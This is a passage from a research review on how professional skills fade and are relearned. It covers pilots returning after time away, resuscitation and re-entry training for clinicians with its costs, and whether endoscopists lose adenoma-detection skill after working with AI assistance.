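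Long-haul pilots flew a different type of aircraft, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that long experience protects a skill permanently. Thousands of hours may slow the decline, as the Army's results suggest, but long-haul captains spend many of their hours monitoring the autopilot at cruise, so total flight time is a poor measure of how much they have flown by hand.

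### Airline pilots away for up to two years

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-sponsored study, examined the thinking skills of airline pilots who had stopped flying altogether. It compared eight current pilots with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. Half of each group used an Airbus A320 simulator and the other half used a Boeing 737 simulator. Each pilot worked through seven scenarios that together made up a flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, from reviewing the flight plan to landing. After each scenario, the researchers asked what the pilot had been thinking and compared the answers with video and flight data.

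Pilots who had been away seemed weakest in their knowledge of the automation. They often knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight management computer held it, and those who had been away longest were more likely to engage the autopilot systems in the wrong mode. The pilots remembered the basic principles of flight, normal flight profiles and the terrain around Phoenix much better. The cognitive skills of collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more easily than those of predicting, planning and communicating.

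The effects on the flight were mostly small. When a controller asked pilots to climb to 32,000 feet within two minutes, those who had been away took five to eight seconds longer to act. On the descent, all the pilots met the altitude and speed limits, although those who had been away seemed to need more effort. Half of the 24 pilots made mistakes when programming a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop in which aircraft wait to land. Current pilots did no better than the others, so time away is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

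Eleven of the 16 absent pilots came back about five months later. Some had more trouble than before finding information in the flight plan and the computer. Five accepted a new version of the climb request, and Lubold and colleagues report that three of them misjudged the rate of climb they needed. That result is doubtful because the researchers' worked answer is wrong. The pilots had to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes, which is 6,000 feet, or 2,000 feet a minute. The researchers used 5,000 feet and got 1,666 feet a minute. If they checked the pilots' answers against that figure, they may have marked correct answers wrong.

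With eight pilots in each group, only very large differences can be distinguished from chance. Suppose two of eight current pilots made some error and six of eight pilots who had been away did. If time away made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The true difference in average scores would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

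The absent pilots were also older, which makes the groups even harder to compare. On the A320, the absent pilots averaged 65 and the current ones 58. On the 737, the two absent groups averaged 60 and 65, and the current pilots 48. The study is most useful for suggesting which kinds of knowledge to test in a larger group. Absent pilots who struggled to remember things in the early scenarios did better as the day went on, which may be a sign of relearning.

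### The 90-day rule and the return to work

US regulations require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short has to make three more with a check pilot supervising. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest permitted visibility and a landing to a full stop. All of this can fit into one simulator session.

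Private pilots need three recent takeoffs and landings to carry passengers, but according to Casner and colleagues, they can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly alone in good weather. The limit for flying on instruments is six months because it is more mentally demanding.

After a long absence, airline pilots have usually also missed their regular training and checks, so requalification takes much longer than three landings. KTVZ reported that during the pandemic, American Airlines sent returning pilots through classroom lessons and simulator practice before they could carry passengers. One captain who had been away for only four months studied on his own beforehand. In *Back in the Saddle*, Glavan found from interviews at the airline that returning pilots also had ways of telling their colleagues they were out of practice.

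Pilots' own accounts give the best indication of how long requalification takes. A long-haul pilot who posts as wiggy (2022) on the forum PPRuNe needed five or six simulator sessions and a couple of supervised trips after 18 months of medical leave. Another pilot in the same discussion said that one airline required one or two weeks of classes, "quite a few simulator sessions" and then supervised flights with passengers after two years on the ground. This was close to the full course for pilots joining the airline. Both said that handling came back fairly quickly, but that the flow of procedures and managing time took longer.

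These are anecdotes from two airlines, but they allow a rough estimate of cost. Six four-hour simulator sessions, at an illustrative $500 an hour, would cost $12,000. If the process took 15 working days and the pilot earned $1,000 a day, pay before returning to work would add $15,000. On these assumptions, an airline would spend about $27,000 per pilot, excluding instructors' pay. Faster relearning would save money only if the airline or the regulator let pilots finish early.

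### Whether counting landings is enough

Landing is worth practicing, because private pilots lost much of their landing skill within two years, and landing problems appeared quickly when the pandemic cut airline schedules. Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched safety reports filed by aviation staff and found one incident linked to a lack of proficiency in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the eight months after, all involving landings (Fortune, 2021). These numbers are very small, and pilots may have been quicker to blame lack of practice once the problem was widely discussed. But airlines were also flying much less, so the rate per flight must have risen by more than the raw count. In one case the pilot had approached the runway too high, which may have been as much a planning error as a handling error.

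The US minimum of three landings in 90 days seems too low to keep a pilot's handling precise. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 days at that pace, which is over three times the minimum. A quarter of them still strayed beyond the licensing limits. A landing can also involve little hand-flying. A pilot who switches off the autopilot two minutes before each touchdown gets six minutes of practice from three landings.

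The rule does even less to maintain navigation and diagnosis skills. The 747 pilots flew regularly, averaging 13 hours in the week before the test, yet all but one made navigation errors without the computer. On a normal approach, the computer tracks the route and nothing fails, so a pilot can make any number of landings without practicing either skill.

Airlines rely on simulator training as well as landings. The pilots in the 57-person study had four simulator sessions a year, which can include failures too dangerous to practice in the air. But the 747 pilots who said they sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures, so pilots learn the answers and get little practice at working out new problems.

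Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, and note that a desktop computer simulator may be good enough for this. It would be much cheaper than a full simulator. The 1983 results give some support to broader practice, because instrument training helped private pilots with maneuvers it did not cover, though the training took about 40 hours. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, for example by checking its calculations, but they doubt how well people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

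Airlines would also have to let pilots practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that restrictive company policies, and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes, discourage hand-flying. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand, according to 50skyshades' *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills, report shows*. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that investigators reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring the flight and its automated systems.

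## Clinicians: resuscitation skills and the return to practice after years away

Many hospital staff learn resuscitation on a short course and then hardly ever use it. Returning doctors and nurses, by contrast, practiced a whole profession for years before leaving it. Health services test both groups, so their records help show how much a long career protects against skill loss.

*Skills fade*, a 2014 research review for the General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors, concludes that clinical skills decline over 6 to 18 months, steeply at first and then more slowly. Most of the studies it covers tested students or people who had just taken a course. Few followed experienced clinicians who had stopped working, so the conclusion applies better to resuscitation courses than to career breaks.

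### Resuscitation within a year of training

Basic life support keeps a patient's blood and oxygen moving with chest compressions and breaths. Advanced life support adds drugs, airway equipment and reading the heart's rhythm. The GMC describes a 2008 study in which Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce tested nurses 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after training. Between the 3-month and 12-month tests, the pass rate fell from 63% to 58% for basic life support and from 30% to 14% for advanced.

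If nearly all the nurses could pass at the end of their course, most of the loss of skill came in the first three months. A hospital that retrained its nurses once a year would have fewer than a third of them up to standard in advanced life support for about nine months of every year. Even with quarterly courses, most nurses would be below standard just before each course, unless the repetition slowed the loss.

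Hamilton's review of research on nurses found that hands-on resuscitation skills fade faster than knowledge and decline measurably within two weeks. In a study that the GMC summarizes, 35 airline cabin crew knew the theory well a year after training but handled a simulated emergency so poorly that they would probably have mismanaged a real cardiac arrest. A hospital that checks its staff with a written test would not detect this loss of practical skill.

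Knowledge can also fade before practical skill. Ali and colleagues tested doctors who had taken an advanced trauma course two, four, six or eight years earlier. Their multiple-choice scores had dropped, but they still did well on practical tests, even after eight years. These doctors were still treating patients, and those who saw more than 50 trauma cases a year did better at every interval. Each group had only 12 doctors, but the contrast with the nurses makes sense if people lose the knowledge or skills their job doesn't use.

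The nurses' results on the two tests suggest that the difficult parts of a skill fade before the simple ones. Surgical trainees who had learned keyhole surgery lost the finest movements fastest. By contrast, 59 medical students could all use a defibrillator safely six months after training, perhaps because many of these machines give spoken instructions.

Estimates of how fast these skills fade vary widely. *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months* (Landman, de Vries and Binsch, 2022) cites a systematic review of safety-critical jobs, mostly medical ones, that found losses of 30% to 60% after six months and 50% to 100% after a year. It also cites a review of advanced life support in which some studies reported losses of 3% to 7% at six months, while others found that 40% to 86% of staff performed inadequately at one year.

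Part of the disagreement comes from comparing average scores with failure rates. If a class averages 90 points at the end of a course with a pass mark of 85, a 7% loss lowers the average to about 84. The average loss is small, but around half the class or more would now fail.

### Soldiers trained to treat battlefield wounds

Landman and colleagues ran their own experiment with 40 Dutch soldiers who had just finished a three- or four-week course as combat lifesavers, who are the first to treat casualties before medical help arrives. Each test had two 20-minute scenarios, such as a gunshot wound to the chest or a limb torn off by a bomb, on a mannequin that could breathe, blink and lose its pulse. Military medical experts classified an action as critical if an error put the patient directly at risk of dying.

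| Actions performed correctly | End of course | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 84% | 79% | 72% |
| Non-critical | 72% | 62% | 59% |

Critical errors rose from 3.4 per scenario on the day the course ended to 5.8 six months later. The initial rate was already more than half the later one, so insufficient training was a bigger problem than skill decay.

Landman and colleagues note that a relative loss of 14% to 18% is small compared with the 30% to 60% in other high-risk jobs, but it looks larger relative to the spread of the soldiers' scores. Critical actions fell by about 1.2 standard deviations, while the line Tatel fitted to motor skills predicts that accuracy falls by about 0.7 after six months.

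The soldiers lost about two percentage points a month on critical actions, with no sign of leveling off. On non-critical actions, they lost most in the first two months. The shape of these curves is uncertain because a different instructor scored the middle test, and the two instructors agreed only moderately when they rated the same performances. The soldiers had typically read or practiced the material twice during the six months, and the tests gave them some practice too. They would probably have lost more if they hadn't used the skills at all.

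One group in the experiment had ordinary classroom lessons, while the other directed more of its own practice and received individual feedback on videos. By the end of the course, the second group scored 10 points higher on non-critical actions, but two months later its lead had disappeared. By contrast, Fleishman and Parker's trainees, who learned to steer with a stick and pedals, had kept the advantage that coaching gave them. With a complicated medical routine, people who score higher at the end of training may just lose more afterward.

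### Short refreshers or one annual course

Landman and colleagues recommend an extra refresher within two months of the course, though they did not test one. Oermann found that nurses who practiced resuscitation periodically did better after 12 months than nurses who practiced once. Wik and colleagues studied 35 members of the public and found that those who had booster sessions with feedback did better at 6 and 12 months. Landman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which four 30-minute sessions in the two weeks after a basic course improved soldiers' retention.

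These comparisons don't show that refreshers slow decay. People who practiced every month had their last session a month before the final test, while people who trained once had theirs a year before. The monthly group also had more practice in total. Patients benefit either way, but a hospital needs to know whether it can eventually space the sessions further apart. Finding out would require testing both groups after the same period without practice.

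The more practical comparison is between schedules with the same total time. A hospital could replace one four-hour course with 12 monthly sessions of 20 minutes. It would pay for the same number of staff hours, and staff would go no more than a month without practice. The nurses lost skill quickly at first, which is a reason to prefer the short sessions, as long as 20 minutes is enough to cover the parts that fade.

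Refresher training has not always worked. In an Israeli study, Henik and colleagues tested 330 tank gunners and missile operators as they left the army and again 6, 12 and 18 months later. Their skills fell in the first six months and then changed little. Refresher training improved their knowledge but not their practical performance.

Repeated testing also has limits. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023), a review of recent research for the country's regulators, describes a study of trainee surgeons who took regular tests of basic skills while they were away from the operating room doing research. When they returned, they made fewer mistakes in following set procedures than trainees who had not taken the tests, but no fewer in deciding how to approach an operation. Similarly, the airline pilots who practiced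 a few familiar faults in the simulator struggled with unfamiliar ones.

Staff can't be relied on to ask for a refresher when they need one. Mosley and Shaw retested 67 people who had taken a course in resuscitating newborns. Those who failed rated their own competence no lower than those who passed did.

### What experienced clinicians keep

Only one study in the GMC's review directly compared beginners with experts. Maagaard and colleagues taught both groups a simulated form of keyhole surgery. The beginners still had the skill after six months but were back at their starting level after 18. The experienced surgeons still had it at six months. Main and Anderson say the experts retained the skill for 18 months, but the GMC's account mentions only their six-month test. The surgeons had also been doing similar operations in the meantime, so their results do not show how much skill a surgeon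 keeps after stopping work.

Main and Anderson looked for newer research on that question and found a single study, a survey of 232 British eye surgeons. After the pandemic stopped most routine cataract surgery for about eight months, 29% reported difficulties in operating, and less experienced surgeons reported them more often. Cataract surgery can't have changed much in eight months, so outdated knowledge is an unlikely explanation. But the surgeons were describing their own performance, and some of their patients may have become harder to treat while waiting.

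The best evidence on longer absences comes from the Center for Personalized Education for Physicians (CPEP) in Colorado, which assesses doctors who want to return to work, usually because a state licensing board has told them to prove their competence. *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (Grace et al., 2011) covers the 62 doctors CPEP had assessed since 2003 who had left voluntarily and were going back to their old specialty. They had been away for an average of 8.1 years, ranging from 1.5 to 23.

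Each doctor had two or three 90-minute interviews with specialists in the same field, treated simulated patients, wrote up notes and took a test of mental function. Fifteen of the 62 (24%) were ready to work independently. Another 22 needed moderate retraining and 21 needed extensive retraining, starting under supervision. The remaining four had such wide gaps that the assessors recommended a residency, the hospital training that new doctors do after medical school.

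Doctors who had been away longer got significantly worse ratings, and so did older doctors. Grace and colleagues could not separate the effects of absence and age, because the doctors with the longest absences also tended to be the oldest. The assessment may have added to the difference, because assessors had more opportunity to find weaknesses in doctors who had been away for more than ten years. Two-thirds of those doctors had three interviews, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others.

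Nobody had assessed these doctors before they left, and the study had no comparison group of working doctors, so some may have had the same gaps while still in practice. The sample also leaves out nearly everyone who returns. Grace and colleagues estimate that almost 10,000 US doctors come back from inactive status each year, and CPEP had assessed 62 in about seven years.

In England, family doctors (GPs) who had been away for two years or more had to take an entry assessment. According to Pulse's *NHS England hails returner scheme for 400 GPs coming back to practise*, only one GP out of 108 scored high enough to go straight back to work, and NHS England overhauled the scheme in 2016. Schemes of this kind also admitted doctors who had trained abroad and never worked in the UK, so the result does not measure skill decay alone. With a pass rate below 1%, the pass mark may also have been unrealistic.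 Giving the same test to working GPs would have helped show whether it was.

### Lost skill and changed medicine

A returning doctor may make mistakes because medicine has changed, even if her memory is intact, like the accountant who applies old tax rules. Neither the Colorado ratings nor the English test separates these mistakes from those caused by lost skill.

The content of the retraining gives some idea of how much is new. Drexel University's *Physician Refresher/Re-entry Program Structured Preceptorship* covers current US practice, rules for documentation and billing codes, and how to tell patients about medical errors. It also includes work with simulated patients. CPEP's plans include training in modern sources of medical information. Midwives on return courses in Britain told researchers that they had fallen behind on new approaches to the work while they were away.

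Hands-on techniques such as examining a patient change slowly, so poor performance in them is more likely to reflect faded skill. Drug choices, guidelines and record systems change quickly, so there is more new material to learn with each year away, even if forgetting levels off. That could explain why longer absences were associated with worse ratings among the doctors but made little clear difference among the Army's combat engineers, whose work with knots and bridges stayed much the same.

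### What re-entry programs involve and cost

In the US, doctors usually pay for their own return to practice. CPEP's *Streamlined Reentry Program*, for people away for less than ten years, costs $6,750 to $9,750. The price covers a two-day skills evaluation, a written plan and two hours of advice, but technical simulations cost extra. The plan is ready about eight weeks after enrollment. The University of California San Diego charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a three-to-five-day competence assessment, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB).

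CPEP's *Enhanced Reentry to Clinical Practice Program* is for people who have been away from practice for ten years or more, who CPEP says typically need more education than those with shorter absences. Its main component is supervised work with patients, and doctors have to find the supervisor and the workplace themselves. CPEP tells primary care doctors to expect about six months from enrollment to completion, and most specialists about nine.

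In England, the National Health Service (NHS) pays much of the cost. GPs who have been away for more than two years spend the equivalent of three to six months full time in a practice, according to Peninsula Deanery's *Comparison of Schemes*. NHS England offers them up to £4,000 a month, according to its *Financial support and funding*, or up to £12,000 for a three-month full-time placement and £24,000 for six months. But Health Education England says in its *RtP programme FAQs and glossary* that a doctor with a high test score can finish the whole process, including a one-month placement, within three months.

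Nurses in the UK can regain their registration through a return-to-practice course. A 2007 study found that these courses lasted from 5 days to 12 weeks, depending on where the nurse took them rather than on what she needed. Independent Nurse describes a nurse who took a six-month course in 2018 after 18 years away, then got a job at the practice where she had trained. NHS England provides £3,509 per nurse outside London for one route back, and £1,274, including one resit, for an alternative route, a test of competence.

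The table compares these lengths with typical original training, which takes a US primary care doctor four years of medical school and three of residency, an English GP ten years in total, and a nurse three years.

| | Original training | Return | Apparent savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care doctor, away 10 years or more | 7 years | about 6 months | 93% |
| English GP, away over 2 years | 10 years | 3 to 6 months | 95% to 98% |
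| UK nurse | 3 years | 12 weeks to 6 months | 83% to 92% |

Comparing the doctors' retraining with their last three years of training is fairer, because nobody expects a returning doctor to repeat first-year anatomy. On that basis, the savings are 83% for the American doctor and 83% to 92% for the GP. The helicopter pilots' savings after nine years away were 81% to 91%.

The similarity is encouraging but may be a coincidence. The Army recorded how many hours each pilot needed to reach a fixed standard, but the medical figures are mostly program lengths, which administrators set in advance. Nobody tested whether the returners regained their earlier skill. Doctors who doubted they could catch up in six months may never have applied. On the other hand, CPEP's six months include preparation and paperwork, so the relearning takes less time.

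Fees are also small compared with the cost of training a new doctor. One US medical school charges about $66,000 for 2025–26, according to PCOM's *Tuition fees*, or $264,000 over four years at that rate. The streamlined program costs about 3% to 4% as much. Lost income matters more than fees. A doctor who could earn, say, $20,000 a month and has to go without pay for three months loses $60,000, at least six times the program fee.

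Most people who start retraining seem to finish. Of the 22 Colorado doctors who enrolled in the education program, 16 had completed it, three were still enrolled and three had withdrawn. All 16 were practicing when they finished. But 47 of the 62 doctors had needed some retraining, and fewer than half of those 47 enrolled with CPEP. Grace and colleagues did not know how many of the others went back to work.

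Health Education England's *Return to practice* (2014) reports that return courses for nurses have low dropout and cost far less than training a new nurse. It also cautions against overestimating how many former nurses want to come back. In a 2010 study of midwives that the GMC cites, only a third of those who took return courses stayed in the profession, though the study did not examine whether competence was the reason.

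Employers also have to be willing to supervise people who are not yet fully productive. HSJ's *Return to work scheme scrapped after just five doctors find jobs* describes an English program that failed partly because employers thought the doctors needed significantly more paid time in work than the program's budget allowed.

### Where the time limits come from

Regulators differ widely on how long a clinician can be away before retraining becomes compulsory. The GMC's survey found no requirement in Finland or Ireland, an exam after two years in Latvia, and thresholds from 18 months to five years among US state boards. *Success and Challenge When Returning to Clinical Practice*, a report on returning anesthesiologists, notes that some recruiters require retraining after only six months away.

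The thresholds for time away from practice rest mainly on judgment. The usual US threshold is more than two years, which FSMB's *Reentry to Practice* (2025) bases on the experience of medical boards and the expertise of people who assess doctors. In the UK, a working group of the medical royal colleges chose three months by consensus. A GP who had run the UK's first return course objected in *Pulse* that she knew of no evidence that doctors returning from maternity leave, for example, endangered patients.

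Convenience also affects where regulators set these limits. Quebec reduced its limit from four years to three but decided against two, because many doctors leave for research or training fellowships that last two years. The UK regulator for physiotherapists, paramedics and similar professions requires 30 days of updating after two years away and 60 days after five, up to half of which can be private study. By law, the regulator cannot assess returners individually or treat professions differently, so a paramedic and an art therapist who have both been away for two years must each complete 30 days.

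Relying on judgment can still be sensible. Assessors who have watched hundreds of doctors return know something that researchers have not measured, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises boards to decide case by case. But assessors see only the doctors who come forward for assessment, not those who return without one and do well. It is also hard to tell from experience whether a cutoff of two years away from practice is better than one or three.

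The Dutch air force arbitrarily chose how often its helicopter crews repeat their training in escaping from a helicopter that has crashed into water, according to *Self-Assessed Preferred Retraining Intervals of Helicopter Underwater Egress Training (HUET)* (Bottenheft, Oprins and colleagues, 2019). Crews who fly over the sea retrain every year and the others every three years. When the researchers asked crews what interval they would prefer, those on the annual schedule suggested up to 22 months and those on the three-year schedule up to 33. Their different jobs may explain some of the difference, but people may also favor intervals close to what they are used to.

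*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a more detailed rule for licensed operators of US nuclear reactors. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter (56 or 60 hours). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

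The 40 hours look like a judgment about a reasonable minimum. They equal one ordinary working week, and as Gan and Gan describe the requirement, it does not depend on how many shifts the operator missed or how much he has forgotten. A week in a control room may be plenty for someone who was one shift short, but it would probably be too little for someone who had been away for years. Such a person would also have missed the annual tests.

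Counting shifts has the same weakness as counting a pilot's landings. Most shifts are uneventful, so an operator can complete all seven without diagnosing a fault. The annual test and the simulator practice are better because they show whether the operator can still handle an emergency. Gan and Gan argue that an organization should first decide what performance it needs without automated help, then work out how much practice will maintain it.

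Medical regulators could collect the missing measurements with fairly little extra work, because CPEP already tests returning doctors before they retrain. If it also recorded how many supervised hours each doctor then needed to pass the same kind of test, boards would have a relearning time for each length of absence, as the Army had for its helicopter pilots.

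## Endoscopists working with AI: detection rates when the AI is off

Unlike the returning doctors in Colorado and England, who had stopped practicing altogether, endoscopists who work with AI still do the procedure while software helps with the looking, so their skills are only partly unused. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while slowly withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

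The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to judge their work. Detection software analyzes the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. In 20 randomized trials, the software raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

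### Four Polish centers before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same endoscopists worked with and without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each center after the change. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

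| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). That change in odds would lower the original 28.4% rate to about 21%, with a plausible range of 17% to 26%.

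The fall was very uneven. The detection rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the centers where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the highest rates fell most, but not why the overall average fell, since low rates should then have risen, and detection fell at all four centers.

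Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presented the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. But Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, said in the same article that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI. All four centers introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed in Polish colonoscopy that winter could have affected the results.

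Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. But the extra procedures at least partly replaced screening ones, so the total workload may have risen much less than that. A change in the kind of patient seems a more serious possibility.

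Patients in the second period had a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower detection, and 45% were men instead of 38%, which would raise it. Age alone can't explain much of the fall. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall detection rate by six points. The medians suggest a much smaller shift. Other differences between the patients are harder to rule out, because the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

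The detection rate with AI on was also lower than expected. If AI had added the usual eight percentage points to the old unassisted rate of 28.4%, endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 36% of patients. They found them in 25.3%, which was below even the old unassisted rate, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Rates with and without AI would both be lower if patients had fewer adenomas, or if endoscopists had begun to search less carefully all the time. Budzyń and colleagues favor an explanation of the second kind, and suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with endoscopists whose unassisted performance had already declined.

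In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report withdrawal times, which measure how long endoscopists spend inspecting the bowel. An endoscopist who spends six minutes will probably miss more than one who spends ten, so these times would have shown whether the endoscopists had simply sped up. She also notes that the overall detection rate was 25.7%, below the US target of 35%, so the results may not apply to American endoscopists.

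Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that real skill loss should also have reduced the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. Neither showed a statistically significant fall. But adenomas per colonoscopy dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure. The drop missed significance (p = 0.07) because the number varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but there were only about 90 in total, too few to rule out a substantial loss.

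Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged many of these weaknesses in their paper. They argued that the larger share of men should have raised detection, and that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. They described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials in their reply to letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study. The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study can't show how much of it AI caused.

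### Less skill or less careful looking

Even if AI caused the whole fall, skill decay is an unlikely explanation, because the endoscopists kept practicing. In the three months after they started using AI, they did at least 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without it, not many fewer than the 795 they had done before. In Tatel's pooled data, even a little practice was associated with much slower skill loss, and these endoscopists also had decades of overlearning. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought a change of habits might be responsible.

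People who expect help may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and focused without AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, and one in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. The habit of waiting for the software to mark something could carry over to days when it is off.

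It makes no difference to the patient whether a doctor missed an adenoma through lost skill or inattention, but only lost skill should need retraining.

A trial could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year or so. Everyone would then look for polyps in the same recorded colonoscopies with the AI off, and a random half of each group would be told beforehand that their head of department would see their scores. If reduced effort explains the difference, the AI users who were told this should match the non-AI group from the first recordings. If they have lost skill, they should do worse at first and improve only with practice. A bad habit that people can't drop at will would look like lost skill in this test, but it would also need retraining.

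Recordings would be better than ordinary patients for this purpose because detection rates vary so much by chance. Over 50 colonoscopies, the measured rate of an endoscopist whose true rate is 28% will typically be off by about six points, as much as the whole fall in Poland. Reliably detecting a six-point fall takes roughly 800 colonoscopies in each period, and any relearning might be over by then. However, recordings don't test how well someone steers the camera or exposes the folds of the bowel.

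The distinction also affects what hospitals should do now. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. But the Polish endoscopists were already doing nearly half their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Either AI was not the cause, or ordinary work with the AI off is not enough to prevent the decline. Van de Sande and colleagues also propose auditing performance with and without AI separately. If the cause is inattention, showing endoscopists their own unassisted results might do more than extra practice.

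### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial in which 13 Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

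| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Among the experienced endoscopists, three had lower detection rates at the end and three had higher ones. Their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, so these results suggest that a loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

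Results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret. Its members were still learning, and on average 17 months passed between their first-phase and third-phase procedures, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the problem is a habit of relying on the software, it could fade once the software is gone. The third-phase average would also hide a short dip in detection, because it covers about 174 colonoscopies for each experienced endoscopist. Someone who did badly in the first 20 and then recovered would appear to have lost almost nothing.

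The Norwegian trial might have missed a loss of skill for two other reasons. It did not count polyps under 5 millimeters, which are the hardest to see and the ones AI helps most with. AI also did not improve the experienced endoscopists' results while it was on, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) fits less well with the idea of a temporary effect. The researchers followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, the endoscopists kept using AI for some patients and not for others. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving, and those who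 started with lower rates stayed about the same.

If occasional AI use quickly made people careless, some decline should have appeared here too. But the endoscopists had three years to improve for other reasons, which could have masked a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says that detection in Poland fell mainly among less experienced endoscopists. This is wrong, because everyone in that study was highly experienced.

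Together, the three studies indicate that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely after months of doing some procedures with AI and others without it. They provide little evidence about endoscopists who use AI for every patient for ten years, because no participant went that long without unassisted practice.

### Evidence from radiology and cancer treatment

There is little evidence on experienced clinicians outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

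*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* is better suited to studying the effects of long exposure to AI. It followed three senior radiologists who stopped using AI to find small growths in the lungs after about 26 months of routine use, and compared their readings after stopping with their readings from before AI was introduced. With only three readers, one person's habits could account for much of any change.

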